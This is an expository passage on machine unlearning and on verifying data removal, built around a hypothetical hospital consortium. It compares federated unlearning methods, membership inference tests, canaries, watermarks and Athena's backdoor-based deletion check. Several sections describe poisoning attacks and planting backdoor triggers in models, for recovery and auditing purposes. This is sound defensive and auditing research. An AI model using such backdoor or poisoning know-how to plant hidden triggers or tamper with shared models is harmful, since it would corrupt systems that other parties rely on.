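*Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. Its method leaves the weights frozen and corrects the hidden states while the model processes a question. The correction pushes the model towards answering "I don't know" to questions about the forget set, and it depends only on directions in the hidden states that retained questions barely use. If the hidden states for retained questions varied only from east to west, a correction calculated from the north–south part would be zero for all of them.

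On a 7-billion-weight language model, Nullify took about 5 minutes, compared with about 300 for retraining, and the resulting model was as useful overall as the retrained reference. Zhai and colleagues then tried about 11,200 prompts from six families of attack and counted how often an answer contained a key phrase from the removed data.

| Questions | No unlearning | Retrained reference | Nullify |
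|---|---|---|---|
| All six families of attack, average | 0.391 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Fill-in-the-blank and multiple choice only | 0.285 | 0.210 | 0.030 |
| The other five families, average | 0.412 | 0.072 | 0.108 |
| Plain questions | 0.975 | 0.085 | 0.253 |
| Reworded questions | 0.478 | 0.128 | 0.218 |

The reduction from the original model is large, and unlike Gupta and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues tested a retrained reference. Nullify and the reference had the same average leakage, 0.095, but Nullify leaked more than the reference in four families of attack and less in two. Unusually low leakage also departs from what retraining would give, and for E it can't offset higher leakage elsewhere. On plain questions, which doctors are most likely to ask, Nullify leaked three times as often as the reference.

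Nullify is also a form of suppression, since the weights still hold everything they held before. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that it works only while the correction is active, and they did not test it against attackers who adapt their prompts or can switch the correction off. It could reduce exposure through a service that only the operator runs, but it would not help with the copies that hospitals A to D already have.

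### Data that entered at pretraining

Most of these experiments concern facts that a model learned from a few thousand tidy questions and answers in a short fine-tuning stage. TOFU would resemble the hospitals' situation if they had fine-tuned a public language model on their letters, although its largest forget set is a tenth of the data and E's share is a fifth. But the operator could then discard the fine-tuned model and repeat the fine-tuning without E's letters. Fine-tuning took about five hours on a single chip for Zhai and colleagues' model, so a heuristic would save E's operator very little computing time.

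Approximate removal is more tempting if E's letters went into pretraining, because repeating that stage is expensive, but the evidence suggests that it works less well there. Deeb and Roger's 88 per cent figure was for knowledge from pretraining, and MATS, a research training programme, warns in its summary of their study that tests on fine-tuned facts may overestimate how well unlearning resists recovery. TOFU was optimistic mainly about people who appear in only a few documents, which is very different from the case of a hospital that supplied a fifth of the corpus.

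Success is also much harder to measure. RWKU, a benchmark for removing knowledge about real public figures from pretrained models, provides no retain set. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) used RWKU to remove knowledge about ten people at a time from a model with 3.8 billion weights, and used ten other people as a substitute for the data to be kept. Testing the model on the second ten can show whether it still knows about them, but not how it would have turned out if the first ten had never been in its training data. Calculating forget quality would require a second pretraining run without the first ten.

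Damage to the rest of the model may go unnoticed for the same reason. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for questions that standard benchmarks miss. On up to 98.7 per cent of their test cases, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to questions that the original model could answer. Ordinary users wouldn't encounter failures at this rate, because the study was looking for them. Hospitals A to D would still need to test the model on their own patients' conditions, including those that seem unrelated to E, before relying on it again.

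## Removing a participant from federated training

Most of the removal methods described so far need the retain set. In federated training the operator never holds it, because hospitals A to D keep their own records. The operator has only the shared model and perhaps a history of what each hospital sent during training. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) distinguishes between removing some of a participant's records, removing a whole category of data, and removing everything a participant contributed. E's departure requires the last, which researchers call client unlearning.

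### Federated averaging

Google developed the standard training method, federated averaging. Each round has four steps:

1. The operator sends the current shared model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each hospital sends back its update, which is the change in every weight.
4. The operator averages the updates and adds the result to the shared model.

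The average gives larger hospitals more influence:

new weights = old weights + sum of (hospital's share of all records × hospital's update)

The five hospitals' datasets are the same size, so each update counts for a fifth. If the operator has kept E's updates, an obvious way to remove E is to subtract a fifth of their sum from the final model.

### Why subtraction fails

Suppose only two hospitals, A and E, train a model with one weight, which starts at 0. E's records pull the weight towards 10 and A's pull it towards 0. In each round, each hospital moves the weight halfway to its own target, and the operator averages the two updates.

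| Round | Weight at start | E's update | A's update | Weight after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | +3.75 | −1.25 | 3.75 |

E's recorded share is half the sum of 5 and 3.75, or 4.375. Subtracting that share from the weight, which is also 3.75, gives −0.625. If A had trained alone, the weight would have stayed at 0. The error comes from A's second update, which lowered the weight only because E had raised it. Subtracting E's share leaves that update in place.

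The error grows with every round. After ten rounds the weight has nearly settled at 5, but only because E's continuing upward updates offset A's downward ones. E's recorded share is by then about 15, so subtracting it gives roughly −10, which is twice as far from the right answer as leaving the model alone.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested a similar shortcut in *Federated Unlearning*, which restarts from the initial model and adds the remaining participants' old updates. On small photographs, the resulting model was 40.8 per cent accurate, compared with about 57 per cent for a retrained model.

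### Restarting from an earlier round

If E joined late, the operator can load the shared model saved just before E's first round and repeat the later rounds with A to D. E's data never affected that checkpoint, so the removal is exact if the repeated rounds follow the original procedure. Going back invalidates all the later rounds, a problem that *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) lists among the main difficulties of federated unlearning.

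If hospital E was a founding member, restarting from before it joined means retraining the model from scratch. Hospitals A to D have to do the retraining because only they have the remaining records, and a hospital that has since closed or deleted its data can't take part.

Retraining may still be the best option for five hospitals. If the shared model learns as quickly as Burkhart and colleagues' did, hospitals A to D might need only five to ten rounds to train a replacement. Much of the research on faster methods concerns phones and small devices, for which retraining could be too much work.

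### Replaying the training history

Liu, Ma and colleagues' own method, FedEraser, corrects the old updates before reusing them:

1. During training, the operator saves every participant's update from every second round.
2. When E leaves, the operator goes back to the initial model and discards E's updates.
3. For each saved round, A to D train briefly, starting from the corrected model. This shows in which direction their data now pulls the weights.
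4. The operator combines the new direction with the length of the old update, averages the results and adds them to the corrected model.

For each hospital, the calculation in step 4 is

corrected update = length of old update × (new update ÷ length of new update).

Suppose A's old update changed two weights by 3 and 4, so its length was 5. If brief training now changes them by 2 and 0, the corrected update keeps the old length but takes the new direction, changing the weights by 5 and 0.

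FedEraser should be four times faster than retraining when it uses half the rounds and half the usual training in each. With 20 participants and four datasets, Liu and colleagues found it 3.4 to 4.8 times faster, with accuracy within 0.61 percentage points of retraining on average. Membership inference worked about as well against FedEraser's models as against retrained ones.

But the old lengths can still carry E's influence. In the one-weight example, A's second update had a length of 1.25 only because of E. If brief training from the corrected model gave A an update of 0.01, FedEraser would stretch it to 1.25. No proof bounds the effect of these errors, so FedEraser is a heuristic unlearning method.

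The speed advantage over retraining also varies. In *SIFU*, Fraboni, Van Waerebeke and colleagues (2022) removed 30 of 100 participants in three groups, then trained each model until it reached a set accuracy. On image tasks, FedEraser needed more rounds than retraining from scratch.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) designed *FedRecover* to remove attackers who had deliberately sent harmful updates. It shifts most of the work to the operator, who uses the history to estimate what A would have sent if the model had been different. In the example, A's update was 0 when the weight was 0 and −1.25 when the weight was 2.5, so each unit of weight changed the update by −0.5. If the corrected weight at the start of round 2 is 0, the estimate is −1.25 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 0, which is right.

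The estimate is exact here because A's response follows a straight line, but a neural network's response doesn't, so errors build up over the rounds. The operator therefore asks participants for real updates in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals, and whenever an estimate looks too large. After removing 40 attackers from a model that recognises handwritten digits, FedRecover had the same 7 per cent error rate as retraining and saved the participants 88 per cent of the work on average.

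FedRecover may not save time overall. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) measured 2.67 seconds per round for FedRecover on handwritten digits, compared with 1.47 for retraining and 0.68 for the paper's own method, Crab. Crab stores updates from only 60 per cent of the rounds and 70 per cent of the participants in each. It also skips the earliest rounds, restarting from the fifth to seventh of 40 when few participants are being removed. If E had taken part from the beginning, its influence on those first rounds would remain in the model Crab restarts from.

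Storage is hardly a reason for a small consortium to choose one method over another. At four bytes per weight, an update to a model with 76.9 million weights takes about 0.3 gigabytes. Storing every update from all five hospitals for 40 rounds would take about 62 gigabytes, while FedEraser would need half of that and Crab about 26 gigabytes. Storing the history becomes expensive when there are thousands of participants or billions of weights.

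### Restarting with noise

SIFU, the method that Fraboni and colleagues propose, combines a partial restart with the noise used in certified unlearning. After each round, the operator calculates how far apart the averages with and without E's update are, and adds that distance to a running total for E. When E leaves, the operator does the following:

1. Load the latest shared model for which E's total was still within a set limit.
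2. Add enough random noise to hide a difference of that size.
3. Continue federated averaging with A to D.

In the example, E's total after the first round is 2.5. Under Fraboni and colleagues' formula, hiding it at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 requires noise with a typical size of about 12, nearly five times that total. That much noise would do a lot of damage to the model, so the operator has to restart from a round in which E's total was still small.

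SIFU needs only one saved model per hospital, because the operator can tell during training when each hospital's total passes the limit. Fraboni and colleagues gave each method a quarter, a third or half of the original training time, then compared its accuracy with that of a retrained model. SIFU did best on four of five datasets.

SIFU's guarantee is less convincing for neural networks. A small difference between two models can grow as training continues, so the theory multiplies old influences by a factor B for every later training step. For a neural network B has to be greater than 1, but the experiments set it to 1. If B were 1.01, an influence from 1,000 steps ago would be multiplied by about 21,000. With minibatches of 100 and one pass per round, each hospital would take 1,000 steps in five rounds. The good results on neural networks are therefore evidence that SIFU works as a heuristic,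 but they don't support its guarantee.

### Asking E to reverse its own training

Some methods don't need a stored history of training updates. In *Federated Unlearning* (Halimi, Kadhe and colleagues, 2022), the leaving party adjusts the model to raise the loss on its own records while keeping the weights close to a reference model based on the other participants. Those participants then train the model for a few more rounds. This required 5 to 24 times less communication than retraining.

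*Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025) describes an even simpler method, in which E trains as usual but flips the sign of its update. If the weight is 3.75, E's next update would be +3.125. Flipping it takes the weight to 0.625, and A's later training then moves the weight towards 0. But the operator also has to choose how strongly to apply the flipped update. Doubling it would take the weight past 0 to −2.5.

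Both methods resemble gradient ascent on language models, and neither has a proof of how much influence remains. They also depend on E's help after it has decided to leave. A to D have to trust E because a malicious participant could damage the shared model while pretending to unlearn, as Nguyen and colleagues warn.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Even when records stay at the hospitals, someone who sees a participant's updates may be able to reconstruct its training images pixel by pixel, or its text word for word (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal*). Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the operator learn the total of the updates but not the individual ones.

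One way to do this is with masks that cancel out. In round 2 of the example, E's update is +3.75 and A's is −1.25. Suppose they have secretly agreed on the random number 800. E adds it and sends 803.75, while A subtracts it and sends −801.25. The operator can't interpret either number alone, but their sum is 2.5, the correct total.

This protects E during training but leaves the operator without the separate updates that FedEraser and FedRecover need. Even without masks, storing those updates weakens privacy because the operator must be able to link each one to a particular participant, as Romandini, Mora and colleagues point out in their survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024).

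| Method | What the operator needs | Possible if it sees only totals? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart before E joined | One old shared model | Yes |
| FedEraser | Each hospital's old updates | No |
| FedRecover | Each hospital's old updates and all shared models | No |
| SIFU | One old shared model per hospital and a running total for each | Yes, if hospitals report their own totals |
| Flipping E's update | E's cooperation | Yes |

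With SIFU, each hospital can calculate its own influence by comparing its trained copy with the new shared model. This works only if the hospitals report honestly. If E's figure is too low, too much of its influence may remain, and if it is too high, A to D have to repeat more rounds than necessary.

Starfish, a system by Liu, Ye and colleagues, keeps a usable training history by splitting it between two servers. Each hospital divides its update into two parts that look random, so 3.75 might become 912.75 and −909. Neither server can read the update, but together they can calculate with it and replay the training without E. In tests with 20 participants, attacks designed to detect the removed data succeeded slightly more often against Starfish's models than against retrained ones.

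Starfish protects the updates only if the two servers follow the procedure and never combine their parts. The paper's theorem limits the distance between the two models' weights, but only for losses with a single lowest point. Starfish adds no noise to hide the remaining difference, so the removal isn't certified unlearning as defined earlier, although the paper calls it "certified".

Restarting avoids the conflict with secure aggregation because the operator needs only an old shared model, and A to D can mask their updates again when they repeat the rounds. Secure aggregation is therefore not a valid reason for an operator to refuse to retrain.

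### What verification schemes let E check

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish correctness, meaning that the operator followed the agreed removal procedure, from completeness, meaning that the data's influence is gone. Two schemes published in spring 2026 show how much the two can differ.

VerFU, from March, checks correctness. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, are concerned about an operator who only pretends to remove a valuable participant's updates. The scheme works roughly like this for the hospitals:

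1. E keeps a running total of its own updates.
2. When E leaves, it sends the operator this total in encrypted form, while A to D send their new updates as usual. Each hospital also commits in advance to a short code calculated from what it sends.
3. The operator adds the other hospitals' updates and subtracts E's total, without decrypting anything.
4. E combines the short codes in the same way and checks that they match the operator's result.

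If the operator had subtracted only part of E's total, the codes wouldn't match. The check took about 12 seconds in a simulation with 500 devices and a small image model. A device's total computing time was about 2,000 seconds, most of it for encryption and decryption.

VerFU lets the operator prove that it subtracted E's past updates, but subtraction is the wrong calculation. In the example, E's check would pass even though subtraction had taken the weight to −0.625. Xu and colleagues show that accuracy recovers within two to four rounds of further training, but they don't measure how much of the removed data's influence remains. They also assume that all the devices are honest. The devices share a decryption key, so a hospital that passed it to the operator would expose E's total.

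*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, Islam and Yeafi, April 2026) looks for signs of E's data in the finished model. During training, each participant adds a faint pattern, or fingerprint, to its updates as a form of planted marker. After removal, E queries the new model with marked data, and the check passes if the fingerprint's measured influence is below a threshold.

To save time, the operator discards E's saved updates, adds noise to the other hospitals' updates and applies those to the initial model. As described, the procedure does not correct for E's effect on those updates. Without the noise, it would change the weight in the example to −1.25. Removal took 993 seconds on small photographs, 475 on handwritten characters and 1,317 on chest X-rays. This was 1.8 to 3.1 times faster than retraining, but only 4 to 8 per cent faster than FedEraser.

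Goswami and colleagues say that the noise makes the result formally indistinguishable from retraining, but they state no theorem and give no values for ε or δ. They report that the fingerprint check succeeded but not its false positive rate or power, so a pass is weak evidence of removal. E also has to trust that the operator will use the same model that answers E's queries.

Encryption can also stop the operator from ignoring a request. *EFU* (Mohammadi, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2025) ties each encrypted update to a particular round, so that the operator can't skip or alter an unlearning update, or tell it apart from an ordinary one. This would suit a method in which E reverses its own training. The encryption ensures that E's update reaches the model, but how well the update removes E's data still depends on the method that produced it.

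### Old copies and exit terms

None of these checks covers the models that the other hospitals already have. In federated averaging, each hospital receives the shared model every round, so after 40 rounds A could have 40 versions, nearly all influenced by E. Starfish protects individual updates but sends every shared model to all participants unencrypted.

Old versions of the model can also reveal the individual updates that secure aggregation was meant to hide. In the two-hospital example, A sees the weight rise from 0 to 2.5 and knows that its own update was 0, so E's must have been 5. With five hospitals, A can calculate only the total of the other four updates. But if A to D shared their updates with one another, they could recover E's exactly. E therefore needs them to delete their old models and updates, but it can do little to check that they have. E also holds copies of the shared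 model, so A to D may reasonably ask it to do the same.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a hospital withdraws some of its patients' records from a consortium such as the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres that train models without sharing patient data. After receiving the request, the members decide who will do the unlearning and which method to use. The case does not describe the alliance's actual exit terms.

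Waiting until then would put E in a weak position, because A to D would decide how much work to do for a hospital that no longer contributes, and an approximate method would usually take less work than retraining. E would be safer with a contract, signed before training, that requires the operator to save the shared model before each new member's first round and the remaining hospitals to repeat the later rounds when a member leaves.

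## Testing for leftover data with membership inference and planted markers

Suppose the operator says it has removed hospital E's data and lets E query the new model. E does not have the operator's code or the other hospitals' records, so it can only compare how the model behaves on records E contributed with how a model that never used them would behave. Membership inference makes this comparison with ordinary records, while planted markers require E to prepare before training begins.

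### From loss thresholds to reference models

The simplest test counts a letter as training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, such as 1.0. This works when a model does visibly better on its training data than on anything new. Otherwise the test mostly measures how easy the letter is to predict. A routine pneumonia letter has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and a letter about a rare disorder may have a high loss even if it did. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, recall that many early tests barely beat an even cruder rule, which counts a record as training data whenever the model classifies it correctly.

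Better tests allow for difficulty by asking what loss this particular letter would have in a model that had never used it. To find out, the tester trains reference models in the same way as the model under test, some with the letter and some without. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), one of the strongest tests, then calculates

likelihood ratio = probability of the observed loss if the letter was in the training data ÷ probability of that loss if it was not.

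Suppose a letter's loss averages 1.6 in models trained with it and 2.0 in models trained without it, and in both groups it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the model under test has a loss of 1.7 on the letter, that loss is about 2.7 times as likely for a model trained with the letter as for one trained without it, which is weak evidence that the letter was in the training data. The tester reports leftover data only if this likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold chosen to give an acceptable false positive rate.

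### Results on language models

Researchers often summarise these tests by their AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training record above a random record not used in training. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights and used 128 reference models for each attack. When the models made a single pass over a typical amount of data, LiRA's AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2 per cent. Repeating training data had a larger effect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.744 after two passes over half the data, compared with 0.620 after one pass over all of it.

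Tests that don't use reference models need much less computation, but their results depend heavily on the comparison data. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The study matched training texts and outside texts for vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. The best average AUC was 0.68. When the two groups were deliberately mismatched, scores moved by up to 0.42, and none of the 15 tests that work without labelled examples was robust to the change.

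Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured what a single document leaves behind. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, which covers 50 billion tokens, and inserted documents of their own. They had sorted these into 7,814 pairs, nearly all of them closely matched, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold back. The developer's own model, trained on the same data in the same order apart from the insertions, served as a nearly ideal reference. These are the results for documents that the model had not seen before and saw once:

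| What the tester can compare the model with | AUC | Pairs needed for 80% power at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.566 at best | – |
| A checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model retrained without the documents, in a different random order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The nearly ideal reference | 0.767 | 13 |

Even with the nearly ideal reference, the test caught only 3.8 per cent of individual documents at a 1 per cent false positive rate. Allowing for the noise in each document's token scores raised this to 8.8 per cent. Training on a document shifts its loss slightly, and other differences between documents usually hide the shift. Short posts from a question-and-answer site were much easier to detect, and the test caught 52 per cent of them with a threshold set specially for them. Documents were also easier to detect when they were repeated in the training data.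 For scientific papers, the share caught rose from 6 per cent with one copy to 14, 41 and 79 per cent with two, four and eight, although the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs at each level.

Collections are easier to test because the small shifts add up. This is encouraging for E, which has thousands of letters, but the comparison documents must be of the same kind as the documents being tested. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model also improved on papers it had never seen, by nearly twice the extra effect of training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site, the test wrongly reported training on the papers more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Testing more papers would not correct this kind of error.

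Timing also matters, since documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21 per cent of their peak effect by the end. But later training to follow instructions left 89 per cent of the average effect in place. E shouldn't assume that an operator has removed its letters just because the model has since had more training.

### Why outsiders cannot prove that a model used their data

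Publishers and artists who sue AI developers want to prove that a model was trained on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that membership inference can't provide this proof for ordinary data. To convince a judge, the accuser must show that the test has a low false positive rate, meaning that it rarely flags a model trained without the work. Measuring that rate requires training such models, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat the training even if they did.

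Accusers often estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on other works that the developer can't have used and counting the errors. Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show that this estimate can be misleading. Suppose that when a model has not trained on the disputed article, its loss on that article is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half. Its loss on every other article it has not trained on is always 1. A test that reports use when the loss is below 0.5 makes no errors on the other articles, so its estimated false positive rate is zero, but the true rate for the disputed article is 50 per cent.

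Comparison data collected later can also mislead. If a newspaper compares its old articles with ones it published after the model's training ended, the model may predict the old ones better only because the new ones mention new events and perhaps cover different topics. Some researchers avoid this by comparing works from just before and just after the training cut-off. But this doesn't test older works, and the stated cut-off may be wrong. The test may also have little power, because the developer could have collected the newspaper's articles a year before the cut-off and never trained on the ones being tested.

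Another proposal is to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published work than to its unpublished drafts. Drafts usually differ from the final version in quality and completeness, so the model may assign the final version a higher probability even if it was trained on neither. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer who excluded the books would still train on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. The model would therefore assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, and the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

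The argument is convincing for closed commercial models, where the accuser can't train the missing reference model. But when a developer publishes its data and methods, an outsider with enough computing power can train one. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a retrained reference model was almost as good as the nearly ideal one, although it had the advantage of using exactly the same data mixture. Zhang and colleagues accept that membership inference is sound when researchers control the training and can repeat it.

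### Close neighbours of a training record

A membership inference test with a low average false positive rate can still fail on records that resemble the training data. Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an auditor uses such a test to accuse a company of training on private images. The company responds with new, closely similar images that everyone agrees it never used. If the test flags those too, the judge has little reason to trust it. In Rezaei and Liu's experiments, the false positive rate on such similar records was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that these tests can often identify a group of similar records that the model has memorised, but not which of them it trained on.

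In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with news stories, which many websites republish with small changes. They repeatedly fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion weights, sometimes leaving out a story but keeping its near-duplicates. They set LiRA's threshold for a false positive rate of 1 per cent, using models trained without the story or any of its variants. When the near-duplicates were kept, LiRA flagged 99.7 per cent of the absent stories as training data. Removing close duplicates before fine-tuning didn't solve the problem, because the remaining looser variants still caused false positives.

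Hospital E could easily make this mistake if A had imported some of E's letters, because a test that ignored A's copies could report leftover data even after honest retraining. E can avoid this by calibrating the test on reference models trained with A's copies included. In a similar experiment with Wikipedia passages, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4 to 81 per cent. When the reference models were also trained on the near-duplicates, the test could again detect almost perfectly whether the exact passage had been in the training data.

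The remedy may not work for the hospitals' diagnostic model. In image classifiers, near-duplicates largely replaced the effect of the exact record, and the AUC for detecting that record fell to 0.52 even with suitable references. If A and E both hold a patient's record, a test might be unable to tell a model that still used both copies from one that used only A's. E's copy would also have little separate effect for the operator to remove.

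### What changes for a leaving party

E wants to know whether its letters still influence the model, and would ideally like evidence that they don't. It already knows that the letters went into the model, and the operator presumably has records showing this. A newspaper suing an AI company, by contrast, has to prove that its articles went in.

For this purpose the power of the test matters as much as its false positive rate. Suppose E initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator removed its data and a 50 per cent chance that it did nothing. The table shows how a clean result should change E's opinion:

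| Test | False positive rate | Power | Chance of removal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One letter | 1% | 3.8% | 50.7% |
| 13 matched pairs | 5% | 80% | 82.6% |
| A larger set of pairs | 5% | 99% | 99.0% |

The first two rows use Banaei and colleagues' results with the nearly ideal reference. A clean result on a single letter is practically worthless. If E doesn't know the power of its test, it can't tell which row applies.

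E can estimate the test's power if it holds the earlier model, as every participant in federated averaging does, by running the test on that model first. If the test finds nothing there, it isn't sensitive enough to be informative about the new model. A strong result on the old model shows that the test can detect a complete failure to remove E's data. Partial removal is harder to detect. If a tenth of the average effect remained and the variation between documents stayed the same, a test would need about 100 times as many pairs, or roughly 1,200 instead of 13.

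Comparing the original and unlearned models can also help. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that a membership test using both outperformed existing methods, although the test targeted records that stayed in the training data. If the unlearned model is much less confident than the original on E's letters but not on similar letters from A, the operator has probably done something to E's data. The comparison doesn't show how much remains, because the unlearned model could still be more confident on E's letters than one never trained on them.

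The test's power also depends on which letters are tested. Models memorise some records much more than others, so testing random records tends to underestimate what remains after unlearning, according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025). E should include its most unusual cases. E may still be unable to match published results, because tests designed to evaluate unlearning often assume access to the weights, according to *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026). A model can also pass one kind of check while failing another, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, so E and the operator would do better to agree on the test before either sees any results.

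The best reference models for E's purpose are trained only on the retain set. The operator could use one of these models in place of the shared model, so they are more useful for checking a claim that the operator retrained than for defending a decision not to retrain.

If E plans ahead, it can get a known false positive rate without any reference models. Before training, it could match 100 pairs of similar letters and use coin flips, as Banaei and colleagues did, to choose which letter in each pair to contribute, keeping the other private. If the operator later removes E's data completely, the final model can't depend on the coin flips. The contributed letter should then have the lower loss in about 50 pairs, and in 59 or more only about 4 per cent of the time. This holds even if A has copies of some letters, provided A would have had them whichever way the coin fell. The drawback is that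 the shared model never learns from the 100 letters E keeps private.

### Canaries and the rank bound

Canaries use the same randomness, but with invented material. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could hide a random string in a web page's code, where readers wouldn't see it. Hospital E could write a letter about an invented patient, choose a reference code at random from a list of 100 meaningless codes, and put it in the footer. The hospital would keep the other 99 codes secret and unused.

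To test a model, E calculates its loss on the letter with each of the 100 codes and ranks them from lowest to highest. It reports leftover data if the real code is among the k lowest. The proof that this test has a low false positive rate is short:

1. Take any model trained without the canary, and let N be the number of alternatives, including the real one.
2. At most k of the N codes can be among that model's k lowest.
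3. E drew the real code at random and independently of the model, so the chance that it is one of them is at most k/N.
4. This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

The false positive rate is therefore at most k/N. With 100 codes and k = 1, it is at most 1 per cent. E doesn't need to know what else was in the training data, and nobody has to train another model. The model may be biased towards some codes for reasons E doesn't know, but E's random draw is no more likely to pick those codes than any others.

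The bound depends on two conditions. E must draw every code with equal probability, so it can't pick one that looks natural. Once E's data has been removed, the model must also not depend on which code E drew. If A imported the invented letter with its code, or if a doctor quoted it in a shared training document, the code could survive an honest removal of E's data. A meaningless code in a footer is less likely to spread this way than a memorable sentence.

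One canary gives limited evidence, so suppose E plants 20, each with its own code drawn independently from 100 alternatives. After honest removal each has a 1 per cent chance of ranking first, and the expected number is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The binomial formula gives the whole distribution:

| Canaries ranked first | Probability after honest removal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% |
| 1 | 16.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% |
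| 3 or more | 0.1% |

If only one canary ranks first, E has no reason to accuse the operator. Three or more would rank first by chance in only about one in 1,000 cases. If E chose three as its threshold in advance, reaching it would be strong evidence that the new model still depended on something E had contributed.

The test's power, which the bound does not give, depends on how well the model learned the codes. If each code has a 10 per cent chance of ranking first when nothing has been removed, the power is only about 32 per cent, because that is how often three or more codes will rank first. If the chance is 30 per cent, the power is about 96 per cent. E can estimate that chance from the old model, and can increase it by repeating each code in several letters. However, a code that appears eight times leaves a stronger trace than a genuine letter that appears once, so it is a poorer guide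 to what happened to the genuine letters.

### Watermarks and extracted text

A watermark spreads a random signal through the text itself. The author uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text tends to favour them too. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage that should have contained about 9 green tokens by chance but contained 28, a result with a probability of about 7 in 100 trillion. They also cite research that detected a model's training on watermarked text even when only 5 per cent of the text carried the watermark. E supplied a fifth of the letters, so the signal might be strong before removal. But someone would have to reword real medical letters to create it, and even a small change can matter to the next doctor.

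Extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage from one of E's letters, the match is unlikely to be chance. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If E tries 1,000 prompts, and a 50-token passage has two equally plausible choices at each token, there are 2^50 possible passages and the false positive rate is about one in a trillion. This is only a rough guide, because real continuations aren't equally likely. E must first rule out that A holds the same letter.

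Failing to extract anything is much weaker evidence than succeeding, because a letter that the model never repeats may still affect its predictions. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it.

### Athena

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, designed a marker test for people whose data goes to a machine-learning service. It uses a backdoor, a pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. For images, it works like this:

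1. Before uploading, a user secretly chooses four pixels and a target label.
2. The user sets those pixels to a fixed value in, say, half of the images and changes the labels of those images to the target.
3. After training, the user queries the model with new images that carry the pattern, and records how often it gives the target label. This rate is p.
4. The user does the same with a fresh pattern that the model has never seen. This gives q, the rate to expect after deletion.
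5. After asking for deletion, the user sends more marked images and checks whether the rate has fallen from p towards q.

Step 3 measures the marker's strength before the user relies on it. If p and q are close, the marker hasn't worked, and a low rate after deletion would not be evidence that the data was removed.

In the main experiments, 5 per cent of users marked half of their data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, p was 95.67 per cent and q was 7.75 per cent. With 30 queries, a user should see the target label about 29 times if the data is still in use and about twice if it isn't. The user reports a failure if the label appears nine or more times, which keeps the false positive rate below one in 1,000. The markers reduced the model's ordinary accuracy only from 91.03 to 90.54 per cent.

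Sommer and colleagues also tested services that tried to weaken the backdoors with three published defences. All these results are for 30 queries and a false positive rate of at most one in 1,000:

| Data and defence | p | q | Chance of missing undeleted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, no defence | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10^−24 |
| Photographs, Neural Cleanse | 75.90% | 10.99% | 1.4 × 10^−7 |
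| Photographs, Neural Attention Distillation | 74.94% | 9.60% | 2.9 × 10^−7 |
| Photographs, SPECTRE | 59.41% | 7.32% | 2.8 × 10^−4 |
| Newsgroup posts, no defence | 75.43% | 4.54% | 2.8 × 10^−10 |

Even against the most effective defence, the user would miss undeleted data only about three times in 10,000. This test is far more powerful than membership inference on a single ordinary document, mainly because the user has taught the model an unusual response and can test for it repeatedly.

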